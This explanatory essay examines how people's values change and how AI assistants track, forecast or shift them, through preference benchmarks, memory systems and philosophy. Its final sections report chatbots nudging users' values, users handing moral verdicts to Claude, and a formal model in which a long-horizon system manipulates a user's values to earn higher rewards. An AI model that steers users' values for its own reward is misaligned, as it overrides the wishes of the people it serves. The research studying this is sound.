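Researchers surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food and crowded places to risk and planning, on a seven-point scale and forecast how their ratings would change. Each time, they also named something new that they expected to do before the next survey, picked six preferences it could change, and rated those preferences then and again two weeks later.

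The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This happened after 17.5% of the 470 events that took place or were under way and had complete ratings, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. The ratings that moved that far changed by 3.64 points on average. The result depends heavily on the threshold:

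| Smallest move that counts | Share of events that changed preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Some of these moves must be noise. If each rating had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about 20% of events would pass the three-point threshold even if no preference had changed. The real errors may be smaller, but the 17.5% figure has no comparison group. Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of this estimate, although ratings around those events could show how much people's ratings change when no event takes place.

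The sample is also narrow. Nearly all the participants were under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Their planned experiences were new to them, but probably few were as significant as the birth of a child. The study is better evidence about everyday preferences than about broad values such as security, which probably change more slowly.

### Whether language models notice the change

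Li and colleagues used these results to set up histories of 360 simulated users. Each history covers six months and is about as long as a 400-page book. A life event has a 15% chance of changing a user's preferences. When it does, a language model invents the event and clearly different new preferences, and the user mentions the event but not the new preferences. For example, one user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct frameworks.

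The test has 4,245 questions, each with five possible replies to the user. If the relevant preference has changed and the old one appeared in the history, one reply suits the old preference. The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8% of the time. Ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing.

Those scores are low partly because of how the researchers selected the questions. They gave each question to five models without the full history and kept only the 9.4% that all five got wrong. This usually removed questions where the reply that looked best without the history was right, so a model that relies on that reply can do worse than one that guesses. When the researchers required only three of the five models to be wrong, average accuracy was 11.9 points higher and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. The 52.8% is therefore not an estimate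 of the share of ordinary requests that a model would handle well.

Comparisons within the test are more informative. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was only 2.7 points before rounding (25.1% against 27.9%), so most errors had causes other than the change. When models got a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if they spread their errors evenly across the wrong replies. The figure was 38.2% for histories written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% for those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those written by Gemini 3 Flash. The evidence that models favour old preferences is therefore weaker than the overall average suggests.

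A more direct test used 200 questions and two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers removed everything except the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later signs of the new preference. They then added one sentence in which the user stated the change:

| What the model could read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
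| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the length of the history was not the main problem. Stating the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. An irrelevant sentence in the same place made almost no difference for GPT-6 Astra but raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 4.6 points, so the result for Gemini 4 Argon is less clear. For GPT-6 Astra, a paraphrase that didn't name the new preference helped nearly as much as the direct statement. GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong when the change was stated, so it also often failed to use the information.

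People could usually infer the new preference from the old one and what the user said about the event. At least two of three annotators picked the intended preference in 86.7% of 60 cases. Their task was much easier than the models' because they saw a few selected messages and chose between short descriptions instead of full replies.

Selecting ten messages with a standard keyword search, instead of providing the full history, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. A message about becoming a chief executive doesn't mention Socratic discussion, so a search for the user's views on discussion is unlikely to find it. Scores also fell, to 21.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 42.0% for Gemini 4 Argon, when the models answered from their own notes on the relevant conversations, even though their instructions told them to record changed preferences. An assistant that keeps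 only a summary of Mara's preferences could lose the one message that explains why they changed.

### What simulated users can't show

The simulated users change in ways that are plausible according to a language model, and the annotators' agreement shows only that people find these changes plausible too. A real person promoted to chief executive might love Socratic discussion more than ever, because everyone at work now wants a quick decision from her. A model could therefore do well on this test by predicting how people usually change after a promotion, and still misjudge someone who reacts differently.

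The simulated preferences also stay fixed until an event changes them, so the test doesn't cover slow drift. It includes no real people, whose ratings can vary for temporary reasons such as a bad night's sleep.

Preferences have also changed in 59% of the questions, far more often than the human study suggests they do after any single event. Training an assistant to do well on this mixture might make it too quick to assume that people have changed. By the study's definition, an assistant that expected major changes after every planned event would be wrong more than four times in five. If Mara mentions a promotion, the assistant would do better to ask whether she still wants the same kind of advice.

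### Keeping several explanations open

An assistant that is unsure whether Mara has changed can keep more than one description of her. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, built a system that keeps five hypotheses about what a user wants, written in ordinary language. Each has a weight. When the user chooses between several replies, a language model scores how well each reply would suit someone who fits a given hypothesis. The system converts the scores into choice probabilities with the exponential model and updates the weight $w_k$ of hypothesis $k$:

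$$w_k^{\text{new}} \propto w_k \; P(\text{choice} \mid \text{hypothesis } k)$$

In a simple example, two hypotheses start with equal weights: that Mara wants blunt advice, and that she wants reassurance. She chooses a blunt reply over a gentle one. Under the first hypothesis, the blunt reply scores 4 and the gentle one 2, so the chance of her choice is 88%. Under the second, they score 2 and 3, and the chance is 27%. Her choice raises the first hypothesis's weight to 77%, but the second keeps 23% and can regain weight if she chooses differently next time.

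The system also revises hypotheses as new evidence arrives, merges those that are nearly identical and adds new ones that cover other possibilities. It skips messages that contain no useful evidence, such as greetings, which made up about half of the turns in one dataset. At the end of a session, it updates its long-term memory $p$ of each hypothesis:

$$p_k^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_k + \alpha\,w_k \qquad\qquad \alpha = (1 - e^{-n})\sqrt{1 - H}$$

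Here $n$ is the number of useful turns, and $H$ measures how evenly the weights are spread, from 0 when one hypothesis has all the weight to 1 when they are equal. α acts like the gain in the tracking model but can be much larger. If three useful turns leave the five hypotheses with weights of 70%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%, α is 0.58. One short, one-sided conversation can therefore outweigh everything the system had stored about those hypotheses. Storing hypotheses by topic limits this effect, since a conversation about work on a bad evening needn't affect advice about family. But α doesn't depend on the memory's age, whereas the gain in the tracking model rises after a long silence.

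Shen and colleagues tested the system on 50 people from PRISM, a dataset of real choices between chatbot replies, and on 50 simulated users from another dataset. After 20 turns, it predicted 61.4% of the real choices and 37.7% of the simulated ones. The next best method, which kept a short running summary of each user, predicted 54.4% and 30.4%. The summary method did particularly badly when users moved to a new session. Among the 20 PRISM users with the most sessions, the system predicted 53.0% of choices and the summary method 42.2%.

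These results suggest that keeping alternatives helps when a person's immediate needs vary. They don't show that the system can detect a lasting change in values, because the sampled users averaged only 24 to 27 turns each. The system also needs people to choose between replies, so it can't learn directly from a complaint such as "you keep treating me as if I were still 24."

### Updating memories of real conversations

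*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models' memory on 2,500 dialogues between real people and chatbots. In one task, a model received stored memories of a user and a new conversation, and had to decide which memories to keep, add or change. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 0.78, where 1 would mean that it recorded everything it should and nothing else. Two human annotators scored only 0.84 when compared with each other, so the model was closer to human performance than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

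The update task is less natural than the source of its data suggests, because GPT-5.2 wrote the new conversations and was told whether each should lead to a memory being kept, added or changed. People then checked the conversations. GPT-5.2 may have had an advantage on material it had written, and the task doesn't show how often real users' preferences changed.

Finding personal information in the original dialogues was harder. The best F1 score was 0.67, and every model missed more of what users implied than of what they said outright. GPT-4.1-mini found 55% of what users said outright but only 0.3% of what they implied. Such a model might record that Mara has changed jobs but miss the signs that she regrets it.

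Dedicated memory systems mostly found more but were less accurate. One recovered 93% of the information that annotators considered correct, yet only 5% of what it stored was correct. With that much false information in memory, an assistant could easily infer that a person had changed when an earlier record was simply wrong. The memory systems were also worse than the underlying model at separating facts about a user from fiction and role-play. If Mara asked for help with a story whose narrator can't stand her family, such a system might record that Mara no longer cares about her own.

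## Predicting a person's future values

An assistant can notice a change in Mara's values only after it happens, but she has to make some decisions before then. At 27, for example, she is considering a thirty-year mortgage.

### Forecasts and idealised projections

A forecast predicts the values a person will actually have later. An idealised projection estimates the values they would have if they were better informed or had reflected more, whether or not they ever come to hold those values.

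A forecast of how a person's values will change can be the opposite of an idealised projection, which describes how they would change after careful reflection. Suppose Mara's colleagues talk constantly about promotion, and people who join firms like hers usually come to care more about achievement. The forecast is that achievement will matter more to her at 36 than it does now. But suppose she would decide that she had mostly absorbed her colleagues' ambitions if she took a month off and talked frankly with people twenty years into the same career. The idealised projection is then that achievement would matter less to her. Both can be correct, because she may never take that month off.

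An assistant that presents the forecast as advice wrongly treats the culture of Mara's office as a guide to what she ought to want. If it instead presents the projection as a forecast, it plans for values she may never hold. Only the forecast is easy to check, by asking Mara about her values again when she is 36.

### A simple forecast

The simplest reasonable forecast starts from the average for people like Mara and adds part of the difference between her and them:

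$$\hat v_{t+h} = \mu_{t+h} + s_h\,(v_t - \mu_t)$$

Here $v_t$ is Mara's score now, $\mu_t$ is her group's average now, and $\mu_{t+h}$ is the group's expected average $h$ years later. The fraction $s_h$ is the true rank-order stability over $h$ years, assuming that people's scores are equally spread out at both times. $s_h$ is less than 1 because some of what sets Mara apart from her group today will have changed by then.

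Suppose three-year stability is 0.8, and each further three years multiplies it by 0.8. Nine-year stability is then 0.8³, or 0.51. If Mara scores 5.0 on security, 1.0 above her group's average, and that average rises from 4.0 to 4.2 over nine years, her forecast score is 4.2 + 0.51 × 1.0 = 4.71.

The typical error of this forecast, as a fraction of the error from using the group average alone, is

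$$\sqrt{1 - s_h^2} = \sqrt{1 - 0.51^2} \approx 0.86$$

What the assistant knows about Mara's present score therefore makes its nine-year forecast only 14% more precise. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the 95% range around the forecast of 4.71 runs from about 3.0 to past the top of the six-point scale. The forecast also assumes that the group trend is right, but studies disagree even about the trend's direction after age 40.

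### Why stability may level off

Geometric decay assumes that Mara's past affects her future values only through her present ones. That may be too pessimistic. Her upbringing and temperament may keep pulling her towards the same priorities, so a value that rises during a crisis later returns to its usual level. In that case, her difference from the group has a lasting part and a changing part, and only the changing part decays.

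Suppose the lasting part accounts for half the variance between people, and the changing part has a three-year stability of 0.6. Three-year stability is still 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, but the long-term forecasts are very different:

| Years ahead | Stability if all of it decays | Reduction in error | Stability if half the variance lasts | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 40% | 0.80 | 40% |
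| 9 | 0.51 | 14% | 0.61 | 21% |
| 15 | 0.33 | 6% | 0.54 | 16% |
| 30 | 0.11 | 1% | 0.50 | 14% |

A developer can't work out which pattern is right from two surveys three years apart, because both patterns give 0.8, but could do so with a third survey. Stability also tends to rise with age, so Mara's values may be less stable over the next nine years than over the nine after that.

The stabilities of 0.80 and 0.51 are true stabilities, which exclude measurement error. At the PVQ-RR's average reliability of .72, measurement error would lower the observed correlations to about 0.58 and 0.37. A developer who took the 0.58 at face value and cubed it to forecast nine years ahead would get 0.19, and would predict that Mara will lose most of what distinguishes her from other people. Cubing 0.58 counts the measurement error three times, but the error lowers each observed correlation only once, however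 far apart the surveys are. The developer should therefore correct for it before compounding.

Mara's own score needs the same correction, unless the assistant has already pulled it towards the group average. If her 5.0 comes straight from the questionnaire, the assistant should carry forward 0.72 × 0.51, or 0.37 points, instead of 0.51.

### The end of history illusion

The assistant could also ask Mara how she expects to change. She knows about her own plans, which group averages don't reflect, but there is evidence that people underestimate how much they will change.

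Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten of Schwartz's values. They then randomly assigned each person to answer again, either as they thought they would in ten years (predictors) or as they would have ten years earlier (reporters). The researchers measured the size of each change, ignoring its direction, and compared predictors of a given age with reporters ten years older, for example the change 27-year-olds expected by 37 with the change 37-year-olds remembered since 27.

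At every age, predictors expected less change than reporters remembered. The gap was smaller among older people but still present after 50. It was also larger for values (standardised coefficient −0.46) than for personality (−0.14) or for preferences such as favourite music (−0.19).

As The Psychologist, a British magazine, pointed out, the researchers never followed up the people who made predictions to see how much they changed. The people who reported past change may have remembered too much of it. Quoidbach and colleagues could check this for personality but not for values, using a survey that had tested 3,808 other Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the two tests agreed at 0.52, close to the 0.51 for remembered change and below the 0.65 for predicted change. But errors in the two tests would have lowered the 0.52. If the test had a reliability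 of .80, correcting for it would raise the figure to about 0.65, matching the predictions.

A gap between predicted and reported change can also look like an illusion when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose everyone's score for security will either rise or fall by one point in ten years, with equal probability. Someone who knew these odds would predict no change, because that is the best single guess. Ten years later, everyone would truthfully report a change of one point. One version of the study avoids this problem by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change. These people also expected less change than they remembered, but the question is vague and still relies on memory.

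### Following the same people

Later research compared people's predictions with how they actually changed. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 American students for a year and 203 others through the four months around their graduation. Participants rated ten Schwartz values on a nine-point scale, predicted their later ratings, and eventually tried to recall their earlier ones. The study also covered personality and, in the second group, quiz performance.

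Across all the measures, people predicted an average of 0.72 standard deviations less change than occurred, and remembered 0.51 standard deviations less. So exaggerated memories of past change can't explain the gap between predicted and remembered change in these samples.

But some of the "actual" change must be noise. In a separate sample, scores on one of the personality scales correlated at only .795 over two weeks. At that level of reliability, the average person's score would shift by about half a standard deviation even if nobody had changed. Predicted change is free of most of this noise because people make their predictions in the same sitting as their current ratings.

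The direction of people's errors is harder to dismiss as noise, because random noise cancels out when averaged. Participants expected their ratings to rise more than they did, and most people regard a rise in nearly all of these values as an improvement. Those whose ratings fell made larger errors, often because they had predicted a rise. Molouki and colleagues conclude that people expect to improve and neglect the possibility of decline. But a person can expect every value to rise without expecting their priorities to change. If Mara predicts that all nineteen values will matter half a point more to her, her predicted centred scores will be the same as her current ones.

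The longest comparisons concern life satisfaction, and researchers disagree about how to interpret them. American adults rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10, predicted what it would be in ten years, and rated it again about nine years later. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found that people's ratings changed more than they had predicted, on average. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, confirmed this in their own analysis, with an average change of 0.97 points against 0.82 predicted. Yet only 36% of people had expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. People in their thirties to fifties tended to expect too much improvement, and those in their seventies too much decline.

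A small average bias like this is a poor basis for correcting one person's forecast. The bias may also depend on who is predicting. The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found differences between Japanese and American participants. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022) suggests that people base their predictions partly on what they believe is normal for their age. In its sample of adults under 41, participants thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected no further change in either trait, which roughly matches how those traits develop.

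### Projection bias

A related error is to assume that future tastes will resemble present ones more than they do. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin named this projection bias in 2003. In their model, a person's prediction is a mixture of the truth and how they feel now. Applied to a value score, it gives

$$\text{prediction} = (1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{future}} + \alpha\,v_{\text{now}}$$

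where α is 0 for an accurate predictor and 1 for someone who expects no change. If Mara rates security at 3 now and will rate it at 5 when she is 40, an α of 0.4 leads her to predict 4.2.

The bias can arise within hours. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, office workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they were hungry when they chose. The bias may also affect long-term choices. In the 2013 research on the end of history illusion, participants said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay only $80 to see a concert the next week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

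An assistant that knew Mara's α could undo the bias, since (4.2 − 0.4 × 3) / 0.6 = 5. But if it assumed α was 0.6 instead of 0.4, its corrected forecast would be 6, the highest score on the scale. It would do better to use her prediction as evidence about her plans, and to use data from other people to decide how wide a margin of error to give that prediction.

The HorizonBench participants forecast their own everyday preferences up to twelve weeks ahead, and these forecasts could help to measure projection bias. Li and colleagues propose testing whether the forecasts are flatter than the ratings people later gave, as projection bias predicts, but they do not report a result. Noise would make the later ratings fluctuate even if no preference had changed, so the test has to allow for it, for example by averaging over people who expected the same kind of event. If people about to start a new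 job predict an average rise of 0.2 points in their liking for routine and the actual average rise is 0.6, random noise is a less likely explanation for the difference.

### Simulating a person's future

Another approach is to have a language model play Mara, give it several years of invented experiences and ask what it values at the end. This would be useful only if simulated people's values changed the way real people's do.

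Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, created 1,238 simulated people from real answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Each had a position between traditional and secular values, and another between an emphasis on survival and an emphasis on self-expression. They took part in about six conversations each, on subjects such as remote work and the retirement age, and kept a memory of earlier ones. A separate model judged which values they expressed. These are the results under the stricter of two criteria:

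| Model | Expressed the assigned values in the first two conversations | Drifted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

Few personas drifted, but most didn't express their assigned values to begin with. A persona counts as stable even if its responses don't reflect its profile in any conversation, so low drift may only reflect the model's default behaviour. Moderate personas were the least well preserved. Those in the middle on both dimensions made up 19.8% of the assigned profiles, but only 6.6% to 13.0% of the final ones.

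Personal details may have made the personas less likely to express their values. In a smaller test with 82 personas, GPT-4o received only the values, without age, country or occupation, and 71% of the personas expressed them. The smaller test had a different mix of values, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests that telling a model Mara's age and job may not make its version of her more faithful.

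Atif and colleagues note that low drift is consistent with the stability of human values, but they explicitly decline to claim that their simulations match how those values change over time. They are right not to claim this, because the simulation covered six conversations rather than years of life, and nobody in it had a child or lost a parent.

A convincing test would compare predictions with real people's later answers. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses this design. It builds personas of 6,276 members of a Dutch survey panel from answers they gave before 2023, then has them predict the same people's answers from 2023 onwards. But even high accuracy on such a task wouldn't show that a model can predict change. If 80% of people repeat their earlier answer to a question, a rule that copies everyone's last answer will be right 80% of the time.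 To be useful for forecasting, a model has to identify the other 20% and predict which way their answers will move. No published study seems to have shown that a model can do this for individual people's broad values.

Researchers have run such tests for groups. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared language models' descriptions of 40 countries with surveys from about 1999 to 2023. The models described differences between countries better than changes within them. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) trained models on changes between successive surveys in China and the United States, added information about major events, and reports more accurate predictions of the latest survey. Those survey results were already public, so a model might have learned about them in its original training. Even a perfect group forecast would supply only the first term of Mara's forecast, the expected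 average for people like her.

### Extrapolated volition and ideal advisers

Idealised projection has a longer history in philosophy than in computer science. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all about his condition would want him to drink clear fluids, and Railton argues that this is what would be good for him.

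Theories of this kind identify a person's good with what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want for them as they actually are. The ideal version is an adviser rather than a role model, because the actual person may need things that the ideal version does not. For example, a fully informed Mara would have no use for a map, but she would want the real Mara to carry one.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would serve him better than obeying his request. "Coherent" means that the system should act where people's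 extrapolated wishes agree. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but an assistant could try to extrapolate Mara's wishes alone.

One objection is that reflection may have many endpoints. Suppose that whenever Mara thinks about the conflict between her career and her family, whichever she currently ranks higher gains half a point and the other loses half a point. If she starts after a good week at work, with achievement at 4.6 and benevolence at 4.5, she ends up devoted to her career, but if she starts after a good weekend at home, with the scores reversed, she ends up devoted to her family. Each result is stable, and she would defend either one. The order in which she learned things could matter in the same way, and more information wouldn't necessarily lead her to the same endpoint from both starting points.

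David Sobel raised a deeper problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare possible lives properly, an ideal adviser would have to know what it is like to live each one, but knowing one can interfere with knowing another. For example, someone who remembers a hundred lives can't also know what it is like to have known only one.

The idealised self may also be very unlike the actual person. Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that a person who could absorb so much information would need a very different mind and character. If an assistant told Mara that a vastly better-informed version of her had no interest in her brother's band, she could reasonably ask why that person's opinion should count.

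Defenders can reply to the problem of many endpoints by proposing to act only on what most endpoints share. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation's unpredictability its "spread", and wants a system to be more cautious when the spread is large. Both versions of Mara might want her to have some savings and to stay in touch with her brother. But this reply helps her least with the far job, where she most needs help, because the two versions would disagree about it.

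Rosati herself answers the problem of the stranger by giving the actual person a say in the idealisation. On her view, what Mara would want under certain conditions bears on Mara's good only if, in her ordinary state of mind, Mara would care what she would want under those conditions. She might accept the opinion of a version of herself who had slept well and knew the real cost of living in the far city, but reject that of a version who had lived a hundred lives.

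An assistant can readily test only this modest kind of idealisation. It can give Mara the figures, wait until she has slept and ask her again, so its projection becomes a short-term forecast of her answer. Her answer still depends on which figures the assistant chooses to show her.

### Choices that a person can't assess beforehand

Mara is deciding whether to have a child, and better information may not help her. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about most. To choose rationally in the usual sense, Mara has to assign a value to life as a parent. Paul argues that she can't do this by imagining that life, because she doesn't know what it would be like for her. She also can't rely on her present priorities, because having the child may change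 them.

One reply is that Mara can assign probabilities to her future values, as she would to the weather. Richard Pettigrew defends this approach in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015). Suppose that evidence from similar people gives a 70% chance that parenthood would be worth 8 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth 2. The expected value of parenthood is then 6.2, so she should choose it over a childless life worth 5. An assistant could supply such figures without anyone having to imagine the experience.

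Paul accepts that people can collect this kind of evidence, but objects that someone who relies on it alone gives up deciding from her own point of view. The evidence may also fail to favour either choice. If 90% of parents are glad they had children, and 90% of people who chose not to have them are glad of that, a forecast that Mara will be glad is likely to be right whatever she does, so it doesn't help her choose. Most of the parents and non-parents in the data also chose whether to have children, and Mara may resemble one group more than the other.

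Paul suggests that Mara ask herself whether she wants to discover what life as a parent is like and who she would become. She can answer this question at 27, but it may give too much weight to curiosity and too little to how her choice would affect the child.

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that many such changes are gradual and that people work towards them deliberately. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class to learn to love classical music. The student doesn't yet see the music's full value, but has some sense that there is more in it than she can hear. Callard distinguishes this from ambition, in which people pursue something they already know how to value.

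Callard argues that a value someone doesn't yet have can give them a reason to act, though the reason is inherently provisional. A student can attend a music class because she partly grasps the music's value and expects to understand it better later. For now, she may rely on her teacher's judgement or compete with a friend to keep herself going. She may also find out that she was wrong, and stop. This is Callard's reply to the objection that the student seems to have no reason to attend unless she already cares about the music, in which case she doesn't need to learn to.

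Aspiration is a problem for both kinds of prediction. Suppose Mara starts going to concerts that mostly bore her, because she wants to become someone who loves them. Her current profile gives music a low score, and a forecast may be right that most people in her position give up. An idealised projection doesn't settle the matter either, since she can't fully judge the music until she has learned how to listen to it. An assistant should record what she is trying to value separately from what she values now, because if it used only her current scores, it would suggest that she stop going.

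## When the system influences the values it serves

Mara goes to the concerts because she wants to change. But an assistant can change what she cares about even when neither she nor its developers intend it. The assistant then serves values it helped to create.

### A ten-minute conversation

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a chatbot can do this without giving advice. They gave 200 American adults three dilemmas that people had posted online. In one, which resembles Mara's, the poster could move to another city for a better-paid, more senior job or stay in a city that he and his partner liked. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the poster and then answered a third of the PVQ-RR, one item for each of the nineteen values.

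Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers named no values in their prompt and instructed the chatbots not to promote any value, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the post. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

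The main measure was personal focus, which is the importance of openness to change and self-enhancement minus the importance of conservation and self-transcendence. After the second dilemma, it had risen more in all three chatbot groups than in the group that read the fixed text:

| Chatbot | Extra rise in personal focus (scale points) | In standard deviations (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
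| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

After the third dilemma, the chatbot groups' differences from the fixed-text group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and none was statistically significant. The gap closed mostly because personal focus fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chatbot groups, but about a third of the narrowing came from the fixed-text group, whose personal focus kept rising.

Most of the shift was a rise in self-enhancement. Centred scores for self-transcendence fell, but the raw ratings hardly changed, so participants came to care more about success and status without caring much less about other people. Their opinions of the chatbots didn't predict how much their values changed, which suggests that Mara couldn't detect this effect by asking herself whether she liked or trusted the assistant.

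The experiment doesn't show what about the conversations caused the shift. The chatbot groups spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma, so extra time to think may have contributed. Participants were also advising strangers, so the effect could be larger or smaller when people discuss their own lives.

### Values measured during a chat

Suppose an assistant asks Mara about her priorities at the end of each long conversation. If every conversation temporarily raises her answers on self-enhancement by 0.4 points, averaging more conversations won't remove that error. If each conversation also has a random error of one point, averaging 100 of them reduces the random error to 0.1, but the average is still 0.4 points too high. The assistant might also compare these answers with a questionnaire Mara completed when she signed up, and wrongly conclude that her values have changed.

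Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before a conversation, separately from it, or again after a delay. They tested questionnaire answers, so we don't know whether a model that infers values from messages would make the same error. It seems likely, since participants' written advice reused words and ideas from their conversations.

A temporary shift in values can have permanent results. If Mara accepts the faraway job at the end of a conversation, she will still be living with the move long after the shift has faded.

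It isn't clear whether repeated shifts would accumulate over months of use or weaken as people got used to the chatbot. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that some brief interventions have effects that last for weeks. A 30-minute exercise designed to strengthen benevolence still had an effect four weeks later. Five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Both were deliberate attempts to change people, so they are weak evidence about everyday use.

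### Handing over moral judgements

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Another Claude model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to cause these problems and for signs that it had caused them.

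The potential to distort value judgements was severe when a user systematically handed over moral judgement to the AI, which happened in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users typically asked for verdicts, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. Claude gave these verdicts, and users rarely objected.

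Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to actions in 0.018%. For example, some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements.

We can learn very little from that last result, because the method could detect harm only if users showed signs of it in the same conversation. Users who regretted a message could say so, but users whose values had changed would judge the change by their new values and might see nothing to regret. The researchers could therefore have found no such changes even if they were common. Looking at single conversations, they would also have missed any change in Mara that took months.

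Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A developer who trains an assistant to get approval may therefore reward it for influence that people wouldn't have wanted beforehand.

### When actions change the reward function

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a mathematical model of this problem, which they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

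$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of external situations, and $A$ is the set of actions the system can take. Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in. A state of mind includes the person's values, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they evaluate events. $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ changes the situation from $s$ to $s'$ and the person's state of mind from θ to θ′. $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the score the person would give this step if they were in state of mind θ.

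An ordinary decision process has a single reward function, so the best plan is the one with the highest expected total reward. In this model, Mara may score the same event differently at 24 than at 40, and at each age she can also score events that happen at the other. The developer therefore has to decide which scores count when comparing plans.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob scores each exposure at −100, while the converted Bob scores it at +100. For simplicity, suppose both score doing nothing at 0.

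One natural rule is to score each step by the person's outlook at that moment. The first exposure costs 100, because Bob still has his original outlook, and each later one earns 100. Over $n$ steps, the total is

$$-100 + 100(n-1) = 100(n-2)$$

Converting Bob breaks even after two steps, then gains 100 after three and 800 after ten. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he initially objects. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time follow roughly this rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

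They also prove a more general result for predictable settings with two reward functions and a permanent change from one to the other. A system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the person's average score afterwards would be higher than any they could have without it. Suppose that an assistant would lose 50 points in complaints by making Mara more career-minded, but would then gain an extra half a point a day because she would be easier to please. It would make up the loss after 100 days.

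Someone might reply that if Bob ends up happier, converting him is the right thing to do. But this assumes that scores from different states of mind are comparable. Carroll and colleagues describe a case where someone originally scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, but would score them at 25 and 20 after the influence. Both versions prefer to be left alone by five points. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50, while influencing them for the first nine earns

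$$0 + 8 \times 20 + 25 = 185$$

The system overrides the wishes of both versions of the person only because the changed version gives higher ratings. Subtracting each version's average rating, as researchers do when they centre value ratings, would remove the incentive in this case. But the system could still gain by making the person care more about something it can easily provide.

Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but a recommender that does this may choose clickbait, because users score it highly at first and lose trust in the recommendations only later. Some systems also plan further ahead than they appear to. If a system picks each message to maximise how long it predicts the user will keep subscribing, and its developers keep retraining it on the results, under ideal conditions it will end up behaving like a long-range planner.

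### Reward lock-in

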